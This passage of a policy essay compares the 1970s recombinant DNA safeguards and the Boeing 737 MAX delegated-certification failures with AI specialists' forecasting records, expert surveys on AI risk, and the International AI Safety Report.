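| High | Work in which an escaped organism could do severe harm | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

The statement also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, even in the safest laboratory, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that make a harmful product. Its drafters expected to start with strict rules and loosen them as they learned more.

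### Rules attached to grants

The day after the meeting, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. Turning it into permanent guidelines took sixteen months. In June 1975 the committee wrote a draft that many biologists thought weaker than the Asilomar statement. Berg and others who had been at Asilomar criticised it, 48 biologists signed a joint protest, and newspapers reported the dispute. The committee tightened the draft that December.

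NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They graded laboratories from P1, an ordinary room where staff took basic precautions, to P4, a sealed facility. A separate scale, from EK1 to EK3, graded how thoroughly scientists had disabled the bacteria. Researchers looked up a planned experiment in the guidelines to find which combination of P and EK levels it required.

NIH had no legal power to regulate research, but it could impose rules on its own staff and, through funding conditions, on people who took its grants and contracts. It had too few staff to inspect laboratories, so it relied on each university to set up its own biosafety committee. Committee members worked for the institution that received the grant and would often judge colleagues. NIH also had a conflict of interest because it funded the research it oversaw.

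The system did not cover companies that used their own money. *One city's concern* (1977), a newspaper report in The Press, noted that the guidelines did not yet apply to industry. Yet the Asilomar statement had warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems. Scientists from General Electric, Merck and two other companies had attended the Asilomar meeting, but nothing obliged their employers to follow its advice.

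Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH from 1977, found a partial remedy by having the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. This gave companies that hoped to sell a drug a strong reason to comply. But the condition applied only when a company sought approval, years after any dangerous organism would have been created, and it did not cover experiments that never led to such a product.

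### The Cambridge review board

Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) both planned P3 laboratories in Cambridge, a crowded city beside Boston. On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing on them. After another hearing in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also asked for a board to examine the hazards.

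James Sullivan, the city manager, explained how he chose the board's members in a City of Cambridge letter (1976). Some people had advised him to appoint supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted a board of biologists, but the issue had reached the city because biologists disagreed, and he doubted that he could find any without a settled view. He approached residents from different occupations and neighbourhoods, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman and former mayor, a nun who worked for a hospital's board and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. None did research. Sullivan picked every member himself, whereas the citizens' assemblies on AI used random samples.

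Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants and request documents from the universities' biosafety committees, but it could only advise. It met in public twice a week that autumn, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. Harvard and MIT scientists explained their plans, and the board staged debates between people with competing safety proposals. The board had months to hear how the experts answered each other, as Goldman's novice must.

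The board recommended in January 1977 that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with additions. Its members thought NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, so they wanted every P3 experiment to use bacteria disabled to at least the EK2 standard. They had taken the idea from a University of Michigan study. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, praised the board. His only reservation was that he thought this precaution would be enough even for P4 work. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, also praised the board, according to Dalton in *DNA, Eventually*. Praise from both sides is good evidence that the board had listened fairly, though it cannot show that the board's rules were right.

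The council adopted the recommendations on 7 February by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) kept the scientists' whole system of grading and went further in several ways:

- It covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, so companies had to comply as well.
- Each institution's biosafety committee needed a technician and a member of the community whom a city health board had approved.
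- Laboratories had to train their staff, try to detect whether the bacteria had colonised them, and report unusual illnesses.
- A new city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. If NIH later relaxed its rules for an experiment, that committee still had to approve the change.
- Experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 were illegal.
- The city could fine an offender $200 a day and close the laboratory.

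The fine was trivial for Harvard, but a public official now had legal authority to close any laboratory doing this research in Cambridge, whoever funded it. The burden on the scientists was moderate. MIT had some laboratories ready and had to wait, while Harvard's new ones would not open until May or June anyway. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology credits this public process with building the trust that made Cambridge a centre of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted biotechnology companies anyway, but the ordinance evidently did not drive those companies away.

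### Looser rules and failed bills

Several members of Congress introduced bills to put recombinant DNA research under federal law, but none passed. Peterson says they failed because the members disagreed among themselves and because scientists lobbied to keep the subject with NIH.

NIH meanwhile let more outsiders into its process. In 1976 Fredrickson revived a dormant advisory committee, whose members included a judge, two ethicists and two students, and invited groups such as the Sierra Club to its meetings. From 1979 NIH used a single enlarged committee of 25, and a third of its members had to be non-scientists. The non-scientists could question the experts and object in public, but they were a minority and the committee could still only advise.

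Scientists also reviewed evidence about the hazards at workshops in 1977 and 1978 and concluded that the worst fears were unfounded. In particular, the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. NIH first substantially relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and later moved many experiments into lower categories. In the terms of the *Minerva* letter on Weinberg's trans-science, the danger of these bacteria had been a question that science could not answer yet, and a few years of work largely answered it.

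### Responsible or self-serving?

The Federation of American Scientists (1976) called the researchers' effort to devise safeguards "wholly admirable". The researchers had stopped some of their experiments before anyone was hurt, and had published their worries in journals that any reporter could read. Berg also had to spend tens of thousands of dollars making his laboratory safer. When NIH's committee weakened the rules, other biologists objected, although looser rules would have made their work easier.

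Critics thought the scientists had kept the important questions for themselves. Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists, sent the Asilomar conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it. The organisers had invited one of the group's members, the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith. When he could not come, they turned down the younger colleague he suggested because they wanted senior people. In a submission to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), a critic argued that the public had to make the decision because it ran the risk.

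The critics were largely right about ethics. Rules about gloves and airlocks presuppose that the research should happen, and biologists had no special authority to decide whether it should. But the lay board did not address that question either. While the board was sitting, *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976), an opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson, urged it to call for a national debate on the ethics of genetic engineering. Sullivan had asked only about public health, and the city adopted only safety measures.

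The omission of biological weapons is harder to judge. Peterson notes that fear of them was easing because the United States and the Soviet Union were making progress towards a ban. The Soviet government was secretly expanding its programme, but this became known only much later. A meeting of biologists could not have prevented the expansion, but it could have warned of the danger publicly.

The lobbying probably did help defeat the bills, which left companies free of any national law on the subject. Fredrickson himself rejects the defense that no disaster followed, because nobody at Asilomar could have known how the risks would turn out. If the same people had made the same decisions about a bacterium that proved deadly, historians would ask why Congress had left industry alone.

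According to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, self-policing was a small part of a much larger process. That is a fair description of enforcement, which relied on NIH funding and Cambridge's ordinance. But it understates the scientists' contribution to the rules, since Cambridge's lay board could have recommended a ban and instead accepted nearly all of the rules.

### Why the restraint held

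In 1974 the field was small enough for Berg to bring many of its leading researchers together. Even in 1977, Meselson spoke of only twelve other NIH-funded sites. Most of these people knew each other, and a newcomer who ignored the pause would have had to face them at the next conference.

Nearly all of these scientists also depended on public money. Anyone who defied NIH risked losing the grant that paid for their laboratory, so the agency could make a serious threat without any new law.

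The rewards of academic science also made cheating pointless. Biologists gain credit for a discovery by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed the offence. Anyone who wanted the credit was almost certain to be caught, so even a modest penalty, such as the anger of colleagues, could be enough to deter them. Everyone also stopped together, for only about seven months, so few people fell behind their rivals.

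Little money was at stake at first because, according to the Asilomar statement, the technique had no practical application yet. But in 1976 Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. A company can profit from an experiment without publishing it and does not need a federal grant. AI developers' voluntary limits are harder to rely on for the same reasons.

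## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that relied on the manufacturer

The biologists of the 1970s followed rules that depended mostly on their funders, but American aircraft makers face a regulator with much more power. No company can sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, has certified the design, and the FAA can ground the aircraft later if it proves unsafe. The FAA therefore had the authority to stop Boeing's 737 MAX at any point. But it left most of the checking to Boeing employees, and two nearly new MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

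### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The most detailed account of the arrangement is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Much of its evidence, however, comes from Boeing's own emails and test records.

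The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, as have regulators in other countries. The engineers who design a system usually understand it best, and the FAA has never had enough staff to check everything itself. Manufacturers also wanted faster and more predictable approvals, and Congress supported them. A 2012 law told the FAA to work with industry on improving certification. A Boeing employee co-chaired the advisory committee that the FAA set up in response, and the committee's recommendations led the FAA to expand delegation. In October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash, Congress passed another law that pushed the agency to delegate more fully.

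The form of delegation had also changed. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them company employees, and gave each one a contact at the agency. Under the Organization Designation Authorization, which took full effect in 2009, the FAA authorised the company instead, and Boeing chose, paid and supervised about 1,500 representatives. Their questions to the FAA generally went through Boeing managers and advisers, partly to limit the number reaching the agency's engineers. One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives under the older one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and he thought this check had gone.

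The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. There was one engineer for every 62 Boeing representatives, and these engineers also had certification work of their own. The FAA was supposed to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

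### How MCAS got through

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and it decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted the engines further forward and higher up. This made the nose tend to rise too far in some manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

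Boeing had promised customers that pilots of the older 737 could fly the MAX without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA insisted on such training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more. Boeing therefore had a financial reason to keep MCAS from looking important, since a training requirement could cost it $200 million to nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

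The House committee traced what each side knew as the design developed.

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activates wrongly, and calls the result "catastrophic" | Boeing does not report the test |
| June 2013 | Staff agree to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, to avoid "a greater certification and training impact" | Early briefings present MCAS as a change to that older system |
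| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that lets MCAS move the tail further at low speed | Within hours, officials who do not know of the redesign agree to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative questions what happens if MCAS activates repeatedly or the sensor fails | The representative's concerns do not reach the agency |
| August 2017 | Boeing finds that an alert about disagreeing sensors does not work on most MAX aircraft, and a representative accepts a plan to fix it in 2020 | The agency does not learn of the fault until after the first crash |

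Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction quickly, and FAA guidance allowed four seconds. The simulator result should have cast doubt on this assumption, and Boeing recorded it in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four of its FAA representatives knew about the result, but no rule required them to pass it on. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, later found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off, so nobody had tested whether ordinary pilots could find the cause among several warnings at once.

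The 2016 redesign made the assumption more dangerous, because each wrong activation could now have a larger effect. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the simulator test had gone badly. He told investigators that he had relied on the engineers, none of whom reported to him.

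Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision at an AI company. Teal had that role at Boeing, but it made little difference because the warnings never reached him. Their proposal would also require a record, made before each decision, of who had challenged it and what they said. Such a record would have been more useful at Boeing, because a representative had asked in 2015 whether MCAS could act on false data from a single failed sensor.

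Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the House committee in 2020 that its staff had repeatedly disclosed the system to regulators by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA some information about MCAS, but an international panel of aviation regulators found that the details reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments. The panel thought that if FAA engineers had known the whole design, they would probably have demanded a special review and discovered that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) says that the panel faulted the FAA for its poor grasp of MCAS and Boeing for putting "undue pressures" on its delegated staff.

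In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general similarly concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. But the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Better compliance with that process would therefore not have been enough.

### The crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia triggered MCAS. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit realised what to do, and the crew switched off power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

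Boeing had left MCAS out of both crews' manuals. The FAA's emergency instructions of 7 November did not mention it either, and Boeing did not explain the system to airlines until 10 November. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

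On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had again given false readings and triggered MCAS. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. Delegation explains why the FAA knew so little when it certified the aircraft in 2017, but not why it delayed after the first crash, when it had its own estimate of the danger and full authority to act.

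### Pressure on delegated staff

A whistleblower gave the House committee the results of Boeing's November 2016 survey of its FAA representatives. Of the respondents, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Teal and the head of the MAX programme knew about the survey, but neither thought such pressure was a significant problem.

The survey does not show that pressure caused any particular decision on MCAS. Some representatives raised concerns with colleagues at Boeing but not with the FAA. They may have feared retaliation, or they may have thought their duty ended at confirming that a design met the written rules. The second explanation is just as worrying, because protecting them from retaliation would then not have changed what they reported.

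Managers faced strong incentives too. They kept a countdown clock for the MAX's deadlines in a conference room, and Boeing gave Teal restricted stock after the first flight to thank him for staying on schedule. Boeing rewarded the task it could measure, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

The FAA's own safety staff also felt pressure from industry. In a survey between October 2019 and February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service said that outside influence was affecting safety decisions, and 54% thought that the agency delegated badly. Only a quarter of the 7,147 people invited to the wider survey replied, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to reply. But the House committee also found cases of FAA managers overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one about the MAX's rudder cables and one about lightning protection on the 787. This problem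 looks more like regulatory capture than a shortage of staff, and moving all certification work back into the agency would not have solved it.

### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation point to the safety record. Deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in the two decades before the crashes. From 2010 to 2018, just one passenger died in an accident on an American airline.

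The safety record is weaker evidence for delegation than it looks. Better pilot training, navigation and maintenance also made flying safer. Much of the improvement came before 2009, while the FAA still appointed the delegates itself, and airlines kept using aircraft certified under the older system for years afterwards. The figures also exclude both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign. Still, it would be hard to argue from this record that delegation is generally dangerous. According to FAA data, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018, and the House committee examined only Boeing's programme.

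The argument about staffing is stronger. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, so a levy on manufacturers could probably have raised the money. Finding the people would have been harder, since most engineers with the right experience already worked for the manufacturers.

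But to examine MCAS, the FAA needed only a few good engineers with the complete design and enough time to study it, not 10,000 people. It first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself and then delegated it. It also relied on Boeing to point out what was new, although Boeing would lose money if this led to more training. The representatives who had the missing information worked for Boeing and had no duty to report a danger that broke no rule. As a result, the FAA could not tell which delegated work it should take back.

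In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff objected to plans to reduce engineering involvement before certification and increase audits afterwards. They argued that it went against human nature to expect a company to always judge its own designs correctly when a large financial incentive was involved. They also warned that the audits would probably miss unsafe features, which would by then be in aircraft carrying passengers.

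### The 2020 law and the door-plug accident

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, with support from both parties. It kept delegation but changed several of these conditions:

- The FAA must approve each person a manufacturer chooses to act for it, and the manufacturer may not stop that person from talking to the agency.
- Manufacturers must disclose information critical to safety, including how any system that acts without a pilot's command works and how it can fail.
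- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- Supervisors who interfere with delegated staff face civil penalties.

The second and third rules would have applied directly to MCAS. The others are harder to enforce because the representatives still depend on the manufacturer for their pay and careers. Checks on assumptions about pilots can also fail. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

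Early penalties for pressuring delegated staff were small. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported that Boeing paid $1.21 million in 2021 to settle two cases that involved such alleged pressure. That is about what Boeing would have owed Southwest on a single aircraft. According to World of Aviation, the FAA again found problems with the independence of Boeing's representatives soon after the new law took effect, and Boeing agreed to an anonymous survey of all 1,400 of them.

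The criminal case cost Boeing much more. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the case against the company after Boeing reached a new agreement with the government.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel's four bolts to make a repair and had not put them back. Because this was a production fault, the new rules on certifying designs could not have prevented it. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and found that weak FAA oversight had contributed.

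This time the FAA used its stop authority quickly. It grounded the affected model the next day, sent more inspectors into the factories and barred Boeing from making more than 38 MAX aircraft a month. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the 2020 law reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee with authority delegated by the FAA had found that a MAX did not meet the standards, and that a colleague had pressed the employee to approve it anyway so that the company could deliver it on schedule.

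The FAA nevertheless continued to delegate, and in May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. In 2019 the agency had taken away Boeing's right to issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for each 787. It restored part of that right from 29 September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch production.

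## AI specialists' forecasts and scientific panels

The Boeing employees who knew about the failed simulator test had a definite result to report. Governments want such results from AI specialists, but they also ask them what systems not yet built will do and how likely those systems are to cause a disaster. Other specialists can check a report of how a current model behaved by repeating the test, but trust in a forecast needs another basis. Goldman thought track records were the most promising evidence for a novice, and enough predictions about AI have now come due for the specialists to have a track record.

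### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The most careful comparison of AI specialists with other forecasters began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 people took part, including 89 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. The other 80 were "superforecasters", generalists who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments, mostly on politics and economics.

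Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own type, and later worked in mixed teams. They typically spent dozens of hours on the task, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers could reward accuracy on questions that would be resolved within a few years. For questions about 2100, they rewarded people for predicting what other skilled participants would say and gave prizes for persuasive explanations. Rewarding people for guessing each other's answers may have discouraged unusual forecasts.

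The two groups' median forecasts for AI were far apart.

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people survive | 3% | 0.38% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

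Some of the gap may come from who took part. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. AI researchers may also know better how capable a system will become, but whether it could kill everyone depends on how governments and armies would respond, and superforecasters have a better record on that sort of question.

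In 2023 some of the same researchers tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group's final median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Together the groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but they expected one of the best candidates to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of some severe harm from AI, a category broader than extinction, and the worried group 40%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon the danger will arrive.

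### Scoring the forecasts

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these were about what AI systems would achieve on standard tests (benchmarks) or in competition. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
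| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would advance, superforecasters by much more. This is the best evidence that specialists deserve some deference on near-term AI progress. But specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters did on cheap green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and on those questions the specialists were less accurate. They may have been more optimistic about technology in general, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

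Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. These formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen. Still, a minister who wants to know what AI will be able to do next year should look at the current trend before hearing from an expert, and then ask the expert why that trend might change.

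Specialists can learn from their forecasting mistakes when they see the results quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. At first, both experts and superforecasters predicted scores well below the actual results. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

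Forecasts for 2025 were better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a survey run with the group, which writes scenarios of rapid AI progress, the median forecasts were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that most of the respondents were fairly junior people in AI, and that three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI above 10%.

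The tournament gives no evidence that people who were right about benchmarks are also right about extinction. The institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. None of the tournament's forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 has resolved, and the next batch of shorter-range questions will resolve in 2030. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that forecasting tournaments in general use narrow questions with deadlines and clear answers, unlike most of the problems that governments face.

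### Two surveys published in 2026

The institute also runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a round held between 20 April and 11 May. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that

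- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

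AI models have improved at software tasks faster than the panel expected. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Fewer than one and a half more doublings would bring this to eight hours, which the median expert did not expect before 2030. The superforecasters expected it in 2028, so on this question they were not the more cautious group.

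AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed a larger group of AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, it collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

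The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The median year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. When the survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two answers are 56 years apart, though it is hard to see which occupation would still need people if machines could do every task better. Many respondents probably have no settled view and work out an answer from whatever the wording brings to mind.

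Respondents also gave a median of 10% for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", up from 5% a year earlier. About a quarter put it at 25% or more. This question is broader than the tournament's, because humanity could permanently lose control of its future without dying out. Comparing answers to the two questions therefore cannot show that specialists have become more worried since 2022.

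A tenth of the researchers invited to take the survey responded, and those who were worried may have been more likely to do so. The survey's leader defends its method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and attributes much of the criticism to misunderstandings. In the previous round, the organisers found that most groups responded at similar rates. They could compare groups by region or career stage, but could not tell whether people who never answered held different opinions. Staff at frontier developers are probably underrepresented too, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

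### Why a majority of experts is weak evidence

If half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster, their number may seem reason enough to believe them. An old result about voting, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, explains when it is. Suppose nine judges each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and each makes up their mind independently. The majority is right if at least five of them are, and the probability of that is

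Σ (from *k* = 5 to 9) C(9, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 73%,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from nine. With 99 such judges, the figure rises to about 98%.

The gain depends on the judges making different mistakes. If the nine judges work for three companies, and the three at each company always agree, there are only three independent votes, and the majority is right 65% of the time. If all nine take their view from the same paper, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because their training left them all with the same blind spot, the majority of nine independent judges is right just 27% of the time.

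Many AI specialists studied under the same few professors, have worked for the same few companies, and read the same benchmark results. The tournament's organisers also gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and this may have pulled the answers towards 5%.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, the same as the human respondents', and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The researchers warn that these are not independent judgements, because the models probably repeat their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Their agreement may therefore add almost nothing to the original poll.

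Combining opinions still helps with some questions. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's on the questions that have resolved, though it was no more accurate than extending the trend. Taking the median cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most people share.

Individual experts' estimates are even harder to combine. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging their estimates would be meaningless because the three were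 answering different questions.

### What the experts have at stake

Many employees of AI developers own shares in them, and the shares can be worth far more than their salaries. An engineer who holds $5 million in shares and expects a strict safety law to reduce the company's value by a tenth would expect to lose $500,000 if the law passed. That is a reason to discount reassurance from such employees, and to take their warnings more seriously when they also support rules that would hurt the company.

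Warnings that AI could end humanity can also benefit the companies building it, because they make the technology sound powerful and therefore worth investing in. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has told listeners to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. This Czech news report covers a series of interviews with current and former laboratory staff. The interviewers found participants through their own contacts and admit that members of safety teams were overrepresented. The series therefore shows that serious worry exists inside the laboratories, but not how common it is.

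Specialists' careers can influence their judgment, as can money. Neel Nanda, also of Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced it. He may well be right that it does, but anyone in his position would find it painful to conclude otherwise. A colleague who stays because the risk seems small would likewise find it painful to conclude that the risk is large.

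Academics usually own no shares in AI firms, but they compete for grants and attention. A professor who studies AI safety can expect more funding if politicians are frightened, while one who has spent twenty years on a rival approach to AI will look wise if the present one stalls. Campaigners depend on donors who agree with them. A group that exists to stop advanced AI would lose its purpose if the danger turned out to be minor, and one funded by industry would lose that money if it called for strict rules.

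Disclosure addresses only some of these biases. Experts can list shares and consulting fees on a form, but a form does not capture their stake in a reputation for having been right since 2015. Because the biases run in both directions, readers also cannot correct for them by shifting every estimate the same way. A panel can do more than disclosure if it includes people with opposing stakes and makes them answer each other.

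### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, one of two international efforts to pool expert judgement on AI, grew out of the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, to chair it. About thirty countries and several international organisations each nominate a member of an advisory panel, and Bengio leads a separate team of writers. About a hundred experts contributed to each of the two full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026.

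The governments that nominate advisers can comment on drafts but cannot dictate the text. Staff of AI companies can also comment. The report lists contributors' affiliations, so readers can see who works for a developer, although affiliations do not show who holds shares or receives grants. The writers describe disagreements in the body of the text instead of printing separate dissents. Readers can therefore see that experts disagree, but seldom how many hold each view or who they are.

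The writers are not allowed to recommend policies. They can say that a safeguard often fails under attack, but not that governments should ban the model. This rule follows Weinberg's division between science and politics, although the writers still have to make value judgements when they choose which risks deserve a chapter.

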